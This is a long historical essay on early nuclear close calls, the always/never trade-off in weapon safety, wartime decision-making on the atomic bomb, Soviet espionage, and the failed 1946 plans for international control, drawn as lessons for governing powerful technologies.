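# Early nuclear close calls and unready policy: what they teach about preparing for powerful technologies

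## What a nuclear close call is, and how the early arsenal worked

A nuclear close call is an event that could have led to an unintended nuclear explosion or to nuclear war but did not. Most known cases come from the Cold War, the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union that lasted from soon after the Second World War until around 1990. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later. By 1965 the two countries had about 37,000 warheads between them. During those twenty years both governments were still working out who could order an attack, how to keep a bomb from going off in a plane crash, and how to tell a real attack from a radar fault, and they often settled these questions only after the weapons were in service.

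The definition leaves open how near an event came to disaster, which historians dispute in many of the famous cases.

### Three kinds of close call

Some close calls are accidents with a weapon, such as a bomber crashing with bombs aboard or a missile burning in its silo. Official lists of accidents are longer than any list of close calls because the US Department of Defense defines "accident" broadly. Weaver, an engineer at Sandia, the laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, quotes the definition in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*. It includes the loss of a weapon, a fire, or radioactive contamination as well as a detonation. A bomb that fell into the sea without its nuclear material therefore counts as an accident, though it could not have produced a nuclear explosion. Weaver also notes that there has never been an accidental or unauthorized nuclear detonation.

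In a false warning, sensors or computers report an attack when none is under way. The weapons may all be working properly, but a government could believe the report and launch them at a country that has not attacked.

Leaders can also lose control of a crisis even when neither government wants war. A pilot strays over a border or a local commander acts on old orders, and the other side mistakes this for a deliberate move. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the standard example.

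One of these dangers can lead to another. A 1959 Sandia study warned that a government might mistake an accidental explosion for the start of a surprise attack, so a fault in one bomb could cause a false warning and then a war. The National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University that obtains and publishes government records, included the study in its collection *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014).

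### How the bombs worked

A fission bomb gets its energy from splitting heavy atomic nuclei, usually uranium-235 or plutonium-239. A neutron that strikes such a nucleus splits it, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. In a small lump of metal, most neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out, but in a large or dense enough lump, the number of fissions grows with each step. If that number doubles every hundred-millionth of a second, eighty doublings take less than a millionth of a second and split about a kilogram of uranium. That releases about as much energy as 17,000 tons of TNT, close to the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

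Most American weapons after 1945 used a method called implosion. A shell of ordinary high explosive surrounds the fissile core. Detonators set off the shell at many points simultaneously, and the blast squeezes the core evenly. In the denser core, neutrons hit more nuclei before they can escape, and the chain reaction runs until its energy blows the core apart.

The need for an even squeeze helps with safety. If a fire or a hard impact sets off the explosive at only one point, the lopsided blast tends to scatter the core before much of a chain reaction can develop. This is not true of every design, so engineers came to require one-point safety, meaning that high explosive set off at any single point must not produce a significant nuclear yield. According to the National Security Archive, that idea was only beginning to take hold in 1959.

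A thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, adds a second stage to a fission bomb. The fission bomb, called the "primary", goes off first and ignites a "secondary", in which forms of hydrogen fuse into heavier nuclei. The bombs of 1945 had yields of around 20 kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT), while a hydrogen bomb can reach several megatons (millions of tons). Because the primary ignites the secondary, keeping a hydrogen bomb safe mostly means keeping its fission bomb from firing.

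### From removable cores to sealed pits

Early bombs were stored in pieces. Crews kept the fissile core in a separate carrier, and in many designs someone inserted it by hand in the bomb bay during the flight. Technicians also had to install the detonators and cables, charge the batteries and bolt on the fins, according to Sandia National Laboratories. In 1954 George Edwards, a quality-control consultant from Bell Laboratories, reported on how long it took to get a stored weapon ready. Around the same time, two Sandia analysts, Sheldon Dike and Walter Wood, proposed a "wooden bomb" that could sit in storage for years and need almost no work before use. The first of these entered the stockpile in the late 1950s.

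The sealed-pit weapon dates from the same period and met the same demand for readiness. Its core (the "pit") sits permanently inside the explosive shell. This design saved time and, Weaver adds, was safer for the people who handled the weapons. But it also removed the simplest safeguard, which was to keep the core in a separate container so that no wiring fault could cause a nuclear explosion. With the core inside, only switches kept electricity away from the detonators. Small motors running on the aircraft's 28-volt supply turned many of those switches, so stray current from a damaged cable could turn them without any action by the crew.

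Even without a nuclear yield, a weapon can also scatter plutonium if the high explosive around it burns or detonates. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, raised this problem in early 1958. President Dwight Eisenhower and General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had given the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, optimistic assurances about weapon safety. According to the National Security Archive, neither American knew that a design with new hazards was entering the arsenal.

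The Joint Chiefs answered that safety controls made an accidental detonation a "negligible factor". In August 1958 a briefing officer told Eisenhower that with those controls the probability "approaches zero". It is hard to see what data could have supported this confidence. Weaver reports that about a decade later Sandia's own safety group concluded that too few weapons had been in accidents to give meaningful statistics, and that engineers did not know how the safety parts would behave in every kind of fire or crash.

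### Who held the weapons, and what they wanted from them

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency, took over nuclear work from the Army in 1947. It produced the fissile material and the weapons, and at first it also had custody (physical possession) of the cores. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, set out what weapons the forces needed and reviewed plans for using them. Strategic Air Command (SAC), part of the Air Force, held the long-range bombers and later the land-based missiles. Authority to order an attack was separate from custody, and the rules on it were unsettled for years.

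Removable cores had let a civilian agency hold the core of a bomb while the military held the rest. Sealed pits ended this division because anyone who had the weapon also had its core. They also suited SAC's plans. A 1958 Joint Chiefs paper stated that part of SAC had to remain on continual alert, with its bombers fully armed, to carry out the war plans at once.

Soldiers and engineers wanted a weapon that would always work when ordered and never work otherwise. These two demands conflict, which is known as the always/never problem. Suppose a bomb has one arming switch that works 99 times in 100 when the crew needs it. With four such switches, all of which must close before the bomb can fire, the bomb works only about 96 times in 100, so there are roughly four times as many duds. The extra switches also seem to make the bomb much safer. If each switch has a 1 in 100 chance of closing by itself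 in an accident, and the switches fail independently, all four will close in one accident out of 100 million.

A single crash strains all four switches at once, so their failures are not independent, and the chances of each failing can't be multiplied to get the chance that all four fail. The Joint Chiefs' assurances of 1958 had relied on "four separate control mechanisms". In 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and by one Sandia engineer's count the break-up defeated three of the four safety mechanisms on one of its bombs.

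Commanders knew that safety measures could make weapons less reliable or slower to use. Weaver describes how Sandia engineers in the late 1950s wanted to add sensors that would arm a missile warhead only after detecting the conditions of real flight. The Army objected that another switch would make the warhead less reliable. In February 1959 General Thomas Power, who led SAC, wrote of finding "a point of balance" between safety on one side and reliability and quick reaction on the other. Power thought an accidental detonation extremely unlikely, but he did not put safety above everything else. Sandia didn't either. In a study that year, it described the matter as one of "playing percentages" and concluded that any useful weapon had to give up some safety.

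An early Defense Department study, which Weaver takes from Eric Schlosser's history *Command and Control*, assumed that the public would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. It recommended limiting the yearly chance of an accidental explosion to one in 100,000 for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 for atomic bombs. At one in 125, the chance of at least one accidental atomic explosion within 25 years would be about 18 percent.

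### More weapons and less time

The United States has published its stockpile figures. Those for 1945 to 1960 come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993), which also gives total explosive power for every year. The 1965 warhead count comes from the department's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). Soviet figures are outside estimates. *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles*, a table on the Atomic Archive website, lists 200 warheads for 1955 and 6,144 for 1965. Scholars usually give 5 for 1950 and 1,605 for 1960.

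| Year | US warheads | US total yield (megatons) | Soviet warheads (estimates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.5 | 5 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 2,880 | 200 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 20,491 | about 1,600 |
| 1965 | 31,139 | 15,153 | about 6,100 |

As hydrogen bombs entered the American stockpile, its total yield rose more than eightfold between 1954 and 1955, from 339 to 2,880 megatons, while the number of warheads rose by only about 40 percent. In 1959 and 1960, American factories built over 7,000 weapons a year, close to twenty a day. Total yield peaked around 1960, but the warhead count kept rising until 1967, when it reached 31,255. So the number of weapons grew fastest just after the sealed-pit design arrived, when the people responsible for safety had the least experience with it.

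The Soviet column is less reliable. Hans Kristensen and Robert Norris, who compile some of the most widely used counts, point out in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (2013) that Russia has released very little information about the size of its stockpile. Comparing outside estimates of the American arsenal with the official record gives a rough idea of the possible error. The series Gartner gives in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* has 369 stockpiled weapons in 1950 and 20,434 in 1960, 23 percent and 10 percent above the official totals. Estimates for a more secretive country could easily be further off, but even a large error would not change the fact that the United States was far ahead throughout this period.

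The time to react to an attack shrank as the arsenals grew. In the early 1950s an attack on either country's heartland would have come by bomber. A jet bomber cruises at about 800 kilometres an hour, so it takes ten hours to fly 8,000 kilometres over the Arctic. Radar stations in the far north could detect the bomber with several hours left. An intercontinental ballistic missile covers the same distance in about half an hour. Ground radar cannot detect the missile until it rises above the horizon, which leaves perhaps fifteen minutes of warning. A missile launched from a submarine near the coast can arrive even sooner.

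By Gartner's count, the United States had 6 intercontinental missiles in 1959 and 213 in 1962, plus 151 missiles on submarines. Bombers still carried about 95 percent of the strategic warheads in 1962, so the speed of missiles mattered well before they made up much of the arsenal.

Officers have to judge whether the warning is real, reach the president, get a decision and send out the order within those fifteen minutes. In 2013 Kristensen and Norris estimated that alert missiles could launch 5 to 15 minutes after receiving an order, which could use up most or all of the warning time. This is why planners considered launch on warning, the practice of firing missiles on sensor evidence of an attack before any enemy warhead has landed. Commanders could send bombers off on a doubtful report and call them back if it proved false, which is impossible with missiles.

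### Why the record is mostly American

Most close calls that historians can describe in detail involve American weapons or warning systems, largely because the US government has released its files.

The United States has released its stockpile figures slowly and unevenly. The Energy Department did not publish totals up to 1961 until 1993, and the Defense Department added figures for later years in 2010. Officials hoped that China and Russia would respond with their own figures. Two months later, Air Force Magazine's *Atomic Boom and Bust* (2010) reported that only Britain had done so. The Federation of American Scientists' *While Advocating Nuclear Transparency Abroad, Biden Administration Limits It At Home* reports that the first Trump administration stopped disclosure for three years.

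Accident records take even longer to come out. The National Security Archive (2022) published a long internal history of weapon safety by William Stevens, a former Sandia official. It had requested the history more than eight years earlier under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets anyone request government records, and censors had removed much of the section on Goldsboro. A reasonably full version of Sandia's original report on that crash came out in 2021, sixty years after it happened. If new details are still emerging this slowly, the American list of close calls is probably incomplete too.

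The Soviet side has produced no comparable flow of documents, and much of what outsiders know comes from memoirs and interviews given after 1991. Yet Kristensen and Norris estimate that the Soviet Union and Russia built some 55,000 warheads, against about 66,500 for the United States. An industry and a military on that scale must have had many accidents and false alarms that never became public. Part of the difference in known close calls may still be real. In 1965 the United States had about five times as many warheads, and during the 1960s SAC kept bombers with hydrogen bombs in the air around the clock, which exposed the weapons to crashes in a way that storage does not. Without the Soviet files, nobody can say how much of the gap comes from practice and how much from secrecy. The known close calls are therefore a minimum for both countries and a poor basis for judging which handled its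 weapons more safely.

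## How the bomb was built and used before there was a policy for it, 1939–1945

The American atomic bomb programme had cost $1.83 billion by August 1945 and at its peak employed almost one in every thousand people in the country, according to the philosopher Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). For most of the war, only five men had the job of deciding what the weapon meant for policy. Almost nobody in the wartime programme had permission to ask the questions that caused trouble in the 1950s, such as who could order an attack.

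### The first warnings

The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission in December 1938 and published the result almost at once. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, had thought of the chain reaction five years earlier and had kept the idea secret because of its military uses. In August 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Franklin Roosevelt by letter that a bomb might be possible. Roosevelt set up a committee, but it made little progress and had hardly any money.

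British work moved faster. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, sent the British government the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940). They calculated that about a pound of separated uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb, and that it could release as much energy as 1,000 tons of dynamite. Although they wrote that they did not feel competent to discuss its strategic value, they warned that it would probably kill large numbers of civilians, which "may make it unsuitable as a weapon for use by this country", and that no shelter would protect people from it. They thought Germany could well be working on one, since the physics was already published, and argued that Britain therefore needed a similar bomb as a counter-threat, even if it never meant to attack first.

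The memorandum led to the MAUD Committee (1941), a group of British scientists who reported in the summer of 1941 that a uranium bomb was practicable. Their report was mostly about physics and engineering, but it also predicted that the effort would not be wasted even if the war ended first, because no nation would risk being without so decisive a weapon.

### How good the forecasts were

The report gave figures for almost everything a government would want to know, four years before the first bomb fell. The table compares these figures with those for the uranium bomb used on Hiroshima. The outcomes and the forecast of running cost come from Ord.

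| | Forecast, 1941 | Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium in one bomb | 25 lb (11 kg) | 64 kg, enriched to 80% | nearly 6 times as much |
| Explosive effect (TNT) | 1,800 tons | about 13,000 tons | about 7 times as much |
| Cost of the plant | £5 million ($20 million) | at least $870 million | more than 40 times as much |
| Running cost per bomb | $1.4 million | about $97 million | about 70 times as much |
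| First bomb | end of 1943 | August 1945 | about 20 months late |

The yield forecast was more accurate than it looks, because the committee had a smaller bomb in mind. It expected each kilogram of uranium to have the effect of about 160 tons of TNT, and the actual figure was about 200. Ord gives the committee's yield as 3,600 tons, which would be closer to the actual total but would make the figure per kilogram too high instead of too low. Either way, the physicists were right to within a small factor, with no experiment to rely on.

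The committee's estimate of industrial cost was much worse. By the end of the war the American plants were producing roughly a kilogram of enriched uranium a day, as the committee had proposed, but for more than 40 times the money. An American review under the physicist Arthur Compton did only a little better in November 1941. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Compton's group estimated the critical mass, the smallest amount that will sustain an explosive chain reaction, at between 2 and 100 kilograms and the cost of separating the uranium at $50–100 million. The critical mass for the Hiroshima design was under 30 kilograms, which was within that range but tens of times the one pound that Frisch and Peierls had estimated.

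By the spring of 1945, estimates of the bomb's yield were close to correct. Three months before the first test, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Army's Manhattan Project to build the bomb, gave a range of 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT in his *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945). The Hiroshima bomb's yield was in the middle of that range, and the Nagasaki bomb's, at about 21,000 tons, was just above it.

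### Five men and a rule of silence

Officials did far less work on the political side. On 9 October 1941 Vannevar Bush, the engineer in charge of the government's war research, took the British findings to Roosevelt. Roosevelt told Bush to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, and left broad policy to a group made up of Bush, the chemist James Conant, Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the Army chief of staff, George Marshall.

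Bush had mentioned that British scientists gave advice on how to use the weapon. Roosevelt chose not to copy this, and Bush then told the American scientists not to consider, discuss or suggest policy. Ord adds that Bush's diaries show a more personal aim, to silence Compton and Ernest Lawrence, a Berkeley physicist who had been lobbying for a bigger programme. Bush's agency had already excluded foreign-born scientists from the uranium committee when it took the committee over in 1940. It did so in deference to the Army and Navy, although the Department of Energy notes that these scientists had been the committee's main scientific support.

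The policy group then postponed most policy decisions. In March, *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* (1942) reported that questions of general policy and international relations were confined to the five "for the present". In December, his *Present Status and Future Program* (1942) asked Roosevelt to settle the post-war position "at the appropriate time". It was still unsettled nearly two years later. By then Roosevelt had reached some conclusions of his own about post-war relations with Britain. He announced them to Bush in front of Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, so Bush could hardly object. Bush complained in a *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* that the president had thought the matter "only part way through".

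Bush and Conant wrote a paper on post-war control and gave it to Stimson. In *Bush's Memo of Conference*, Roosevelt agrees it is not too early to start on legislation, and Bush says he still does not know what Stimson thinks of the paper. Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945, before any of this was settled.

These men were busy running a world war, which was a reason to ask other people for help. Ord calls the exclusion of the scientists "a large mistake" and suggests that the government could have commissioned written advice from them without having to follow it. That seems right even given only what Roosevelt knew in 1941, because such advice would have taken almost no effort to get and Bush had just told him that the British were already taking it. It is less clear that the advice would have changed the outcome, because the scientists disagreed.

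### Truman's first briefing

Harry Truman became president knowing almost nothing about the bomb. Stimson mentioned it shortly after Truman took office but then let the matter rest because of the pressure on the new president, as he explained in the *Letter from Henry Stimson to Truman* (1945), in which he asked for a meeting. They met on 25 April, Truman's thirteenth day in office, for at most 45 minutes. Groves brought a 23-page report and Stimson a three-page memorandum. Groves recalled more than ten years later that Truman kept interrupting and complained that he did not like reading papers.

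Stimson's *Memorandum discussed with the President* (1945) is the best piece of political foresight from the top of the American government during the war. Stimson predicted that the United States would have the weapon within four months and could not expect to remain its only owner. He thought cheaper methods would probably let smaller nations, or even groups, build one in secret and use it without warning. He wrote that no existing system of control would be adequate and that a new one would need rights of inspection nobody had contemplated, and as a practical step he proposed setting up a committee.

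The Interim Committee first met on 9 May 1945, 89 days before Hiroshima. Stimson chaired it, and James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, was Truman's personal representative. On 1 June it recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible, without warning, against a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. By then Groves's staff had been choosing targets for weeks. The committee was the first formal body to consider the bomb's use and its post-war consequences together, but the question of its use was nearly settled when the committee began work.

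### The advice from below

With Germany beaten, scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory had time to worry about what came next. On 11 June, a group under James Franck, a German émigré and Nobel laureate, finished a report arguing that the United States could not keep a monopoly for long and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for international control. The group wanted to demonstrate the bomb to foreign observers first, in a desert or on a barren island. Franck took the report to Washington but did not get to see Stimson. Compton forwarded it with a note saying that it left out the lives a quick end to the war might save. It is uncertain whether Stimson ever read the report.

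The Interim Committee asked its own scientific panel (Compton, Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer) whether a harmless demonstration could persuade Japan to surrender. Ord reports that the four considered many options and reluctantly concluded that none would work. They also said they had no special competence in political and military problems, much as Frisch and Peierls had said in 1940. By this time Bush's rule had been in force for more than three years.

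The panel's answer was defensible given what people knew in June. Nobody had yet tested a bomb, a dud would have been worse than no demonstration, and there were very few bombs. The test of 16 July partly removed the first worry, but no one put the question to the panel again. Even in hindsight, it is hard to be confident that an explosion on an empty island would have made Japan surrender, since it did not surrender in the three days after Hiroshima.

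In the spring of 1945 Szilard appealed to Byrnes in person. By Szilard's account, Byrnes answered that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. On 17 July Szilard and 69 others in the project signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had been told the surrender terms in full and refused them, and to weigh the danger of an arms race. Truman never saw it. Ord attributes this to Byrnes, but the more usual account is that the petition went through Army channels and Groves's office held it until 1 August, when Truman was still in Europe.

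In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr persuaded Roosevelt to hear his proposal to involve the Soviet Union before the bomb was used, but Churchill rejected it.

### What Truman thought he had approved

Truman later described the bombing as a terrible decision that he had made at the Potsdam conference in July. The National Security Archive (2017) judges that he claimed more responsibility than the record supports. He had gone along with a plan already in motion, and his one real contribution was to back Stimson in removing Kyoto, Japan's old capital, from the target list. Prologue's *'Release When Ready'* (2005) explains that the handwritten note "release when ready", which can look like the order to attack, only approved the release of a press statement.

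In *The Most Awful Responsibility*, published in December 2025, the historian Alex Wellerstein argues that Truman did not understand what he was going along with. In his account, Stimson had argued for sparing Kyoto by contrasting it with Hiroshima, and Truman took this for a choice between a city and a military base. On 25 July Truman wrote in his journal that the target would be "a purely military one", with soldiers and sailors as the victims and "not women and children". Most historians have read this as self-deception or as written for posterity, but Wellerstein thinks Truman meant it.

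Other documents fit this reading. Stimson's notes of his briefings don't record him telling Truman that civilians would die, and a sample announcement given to Truman named "Nagasaki Naval Base" as the target, according to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Most Awful Responsibility*. Truman may also not have expected two attacks in quick succession. The schedule he saw at Potsdam listed one plutonium bomb, the type that had been tested, for about 6 August and the next for about 24 August, but left out the uranium bomb. Wellerstein told William Thomas (2026), in *Q&A*, that no evidence from the time shows Truman saw the final strike order, which Stimson and Marshall approved.

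That order told the Air Force to drop further bombs as soon as they were ready. According to Wellerstein's *What You May Not Know About Truman*, Truman discovered on 8 August, with the Nagasaki mission already under way, that Hiroshima was a city. On 10 August Groves told Marshall that another bomb could be used within about a week. Marshall wrote on the memo that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". That afternoon, according to Wallace's diary, Truman told his cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing because he did not like killing "all those kids". This was the start of presidential control over the use of the bomb, and Truman kept the weapons out of military hands for most of his time in office.

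The argument depends heavily on what the records don't mention, and Wellerstein acknowledges making interpretive leaps. Two facts count against it. Stimson told Truman in the opening lines of his April memorandum that one bomb could destroy a city. And Truman again called Hiroshima "a military base" in a radio address on 9 August, when, by Wellerstein's own dating, he knew this was wrong.

Reviewers have mostly accepted Wellerstein's central claim and criticized his book on other points. Ross, in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*, finds the claim compelling but thinks the book moves too quickly through 1945–1950 and does not show how far Truman shaped later presidents' policy. Lauder, a former CIA officer, calls the case on Kyoto and Hiroshima strong in *The Burden of the Bomb*, but objects that Wellerstein ignores the political scientist Warner Schilling, who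 had argued that presidents tend to make the smallest decision available to keep their options open. The main disagreement is between Wellerstein and the many earlier historians he says he is contradicting.

Truman's marginal role is well documented, while his misunderstanding is a plausible inference. If Wellerstein is right, a president could be wrong about a basic fact of a nuclear attack because nobody was responsible for checking that he understood it.

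### The race with Germany

Fear of a German bomb drove the programme from the start, and in the early years that fear was reasonable. Germany had a secret project by April 1939. In April 1942 its physicists showed a net gain of neutrons in an experimental reactor, three months before the Americans did. Germany could also have afforded a bomb, since it spent more on its V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. But the Nazis had driven out many of the country's best physicists, and the project wrongly rejected graphite for its reactors, lost priority and never achieved a self-sustaining reaction.

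American leaders knew very little of this. Bush told Roosevelt in March 1942 that they might be in a race, but that he had no indication of the state of the enemy's work and had taken no definite steps to find out. Intelligence efforts began that summer. In *Book Review Roundtable*, a discussion of Vince Houghton's history *The Nuclear Spies*, Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues stress that certainty came only when Allied troops reached German laboratories and scientists. One of the reviewers, Joshua Rovner, points out that Groves and others repeatedly played down signs that Germany had no serious programme. Rovner finds this understandable, because missing a Nazi bomb would have been far worse than chasing one that did not exist.

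The project is harder to defend after it became clear that Germany would not have a bomb. Work continued at full speed, now justified by possible Soviet hostility. No official body met to ask whether a project begun to deter Germany should produce a weapon for use on Japan. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory in New Mexico, at the end of 1944 because the original purpose was gone, but almost nobody followed. The historian Robert Messer notes that Truman still spoke of a "race against the Germans" in his first public statement after Hiroshima. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing had he known that Germany would fail.

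### Secrecy and the Soviet spies

Secrecy may have done some good against Germany. Szilard talked Fermi out of publishing measurements that showed graphite would work in a reactor, and this probably helped keep the Germans dependent on heavy water from a single vulnerable plant in Norway. Even this benefit is doubtful, because Soviet physicists published accurate figures for graphite in a leading journal and the Germans seem not to have noticed.

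Secrecy failed almost completely against the Soviet Union. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, passed Moscow a summary of the MAUD report. Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American uranium committee, had meanwhile filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. They learned of it when the physicist Mark Oliphant flew over from Britain to ask why nobody had replied. Soviet intelligence therefore had the British results at about the same time as the American physicists, perhaps slightly earlier.

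In 1943 spies told the Soviets that a reactor could make plutonium for a bomb, and in 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave them a detailed description of the implosion design. By one Soviet estimate, spies handed over 10,000 typed pages in total. Ord cites the common view that this material saved the Soviet programme one to two years. Some of the secrecy also gave information away. Soviet physicists guessed that an American project existed when well-known names disappeared from the journals. Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published an official account of the project, then cut a sentence about a reactor problem from the second printing. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and inferred from the cut that the problem mattered.

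Stimson told Roosevelt at the end of 1944 that the Soviets were spying on the project, but he believed they had not yet learned anything important. Such overconfidence lasted for years. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union could not have a bomb before the middle of 1951. The Soviets tested their first one that August. Rovner and Nancy Gallagher, another reviewer in the roundtable, blame the error partly on the government's habit of shutting out scientists who might have questioned its assumptions.

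The scientific panel had recommended telling the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, and the Interim Committee agreed. At Potsdam on 24 July, Truman mentioned to Stalin in passing that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, but did not say that it was atomic. Truman had reason to think he was protecting a valuable secret, but Stalin had been reading about the bomb for years. Withholding the detail therefore achieved almost nothing, and it gave Stalin one more reason to distrust whatever the Americans proposed next.

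## The attempt at international control and why it failed, 1944–1950

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had argued since early 1944 for a more open approach to the Soviet Union. The United States made a formal offer of international control only in June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima, and the negotiations had failed by the end of that year.

### Bohr's proposal

Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and joined the British team on the Manhattan Project. He expected the wartime alliance to break down after victory and an arms race to follow. In July 1944 he warned Roosevelt that "a perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage from the bomb. Bohr (1950) reprinted the passage in an open letter, *Bohr Letter to UN*. He wanted the Allies to tell Soviet leaders about the project early and offer them a share in its peaceful uses. In return, every country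 would open its major military and industrial projects to international control. In March 1945 he wrote that the offer would look like coercion if the Allies waited until they were far ahead. He did not explain how inspection would work or what would happen to existing weapons.

*Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans 2009) uses British archives to show that senior officials shared Bohr's idea and coached him, although historians have often described him as a lone idealist. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, seems to have raised the problem with Bohr first. On 21 March 1944 Anderson told Churchill that the world would have either international control or a nuclear arms race, and asked to brief the War Cabinet and the chiefs of staff. Churchill refused, writing "What can they do about it?" in the margin. Anderson's circle then got Bohr a meeting with Churchill on 16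 May. Churchill spent much of the half hour talking to his adviser Lord Cherwell about other things. When Bohr asked whether he could write instead, Churchill said he would be honoured to have a letter, "but not about politics". Churchill hoped that an Anglo-American monopoly would keep the peace after the war, according to an Energy Department history (OSTI).

Roosevelt saw Bohr on 26 August and seemed sympathetic. Three weeks later, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, he and Churchill initialled a short secret note, the *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire* (Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944). In it they rejected the suggestion "that the world should be informed" about the bomb, and ordered steps to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians. Oppenheimer pointed out in a 1964 lecture (*J. Robert Oppenheimer*, edited by Meade, 2023) that Bohr had wanted someone with Roosevelt's authority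 to talk privately to Stalin, and had never suggested telling the world. So few people saw the note that after Roosevelt's death American officials had no authenticated copy. Stimson had to ask the British for one, and Churchill sent a photograph of it with a covering letter, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

Oppenheimer admitted that nothing he knew of Stalin's behaviour gave "any shred of hope" that Bohr's approach would have worked. But trying it would have risked little, because Soviet spies had already reported most of what Bohr wanted to disclose.

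### An authority that owns the uranium

In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. Secretary of State Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare an American position. The committee passed the technical work to a panel led by David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power and development agency. Oppenheimer taught the other panel members how reactors and bombs work and drafted much of the panel's report, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies this episode for lessons about later technologies.

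The panel recognized that a large reactor that produces electricity can also produce plutonium, and that a uranium mine looks the same whatever the ore is for. If nations ran these facilities and promised to use them peacefully, inspectors would have to find small, hidden abuses inside lawful operations. The panel also doubted that an agency that only did inspections could attract experts good enough to do them.

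The panel therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority, an international body that would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium and run every mine, refinery, separation plant and large reactor. Only the authority could do research on atomic explosives. Since no country could legally do any of this work, a national uranium mine would break the agreement, and nobody would have to guess what the government intended. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Atomic Archive) states that "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal". A secret bomb programme would need a chain of such operations, and the panel thought that no country could hide them all.

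Countries would keep most research, the production of medical isotopes and, eventually, power stations. They would need a licence and would lease fuel that the authority had "denatured" by mixing in other isotopes to make it useless for bombs. Denaturing was a weak point. Within two weeks of the report's publication, Groves had called together leading project scientists to review denaturing, according to the State Department's press release on *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Zaidi and Dafoe write that it is technically impossible. That is truer of plutonium than of uranium. Uranium heavily diluted with uranium-238 is no use in a bomb, although an enrichment plant can reverse the dilution.

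The authority would spread its plants among many countries. A government could still seize the ones on its territory, but other countries would see it happen and would have plants of their own to turn to. The scheme was meant to give them warning and time to respond, since no agreement could make it physically impossible to build a bomb.

The panel left most of the timetable to negotiation, but said that control of raw materials had to come first and that the United States would still be "in a favorable position" if the plan broke down along the way. This reassurance helped win support for the plan in Washington, but the State Department published the panel's report in March 1946, so the Soviet government could read it too.

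### What Baruch changed

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report and revised it. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN commission, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a rival plan five days later.

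| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and refineries | The authority owns and runs them | Private industry can run them under licence and inspection | No international ownership |
| Response to a violation | Other countries get a warning and decide what to do | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment" | Each country punishes violators under its own laws |
| Security Council veto | Left aside | No veto on atomic matters | Veto stays |
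| American bombs | Given up in stages, on a schedule to be negotiated | Given up late, once controls are working | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |

Much of the argument was about the veto, which lets any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council block its decisions. Baruch wanted to stop violators from vetoing their own punishment. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, now secretary of commerce, thought the veto mattered little, because the only serious sanction against a great power that broke the treaty was war, and the other powers could go to war without the Security Council's approval. But Baruch had stressed the issue so heavily in public that he could not easily drop his demand.

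The order of steps mattered more. Baruch wanted a survey of Soviet uranium at the start, while the United States kept its bombs and went on making more. Wallace complained to Truman that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to play. Zaidi and Dafoe call this sequence a "hidden U.S. veto" because the United States could have taken the information and walked away. They list it among Baruch's changes, but he worsened an imbalance already present in the earlier report, which had also put raw materials first and left the American bombs in place during the transition.

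Gromyko's plan had the opposite fault. The United States would have had to destroy its arsenal before anyone could be confident that the Soviet Union was not building one. Historians think Moscow expected a refusal and wanted the publicity.

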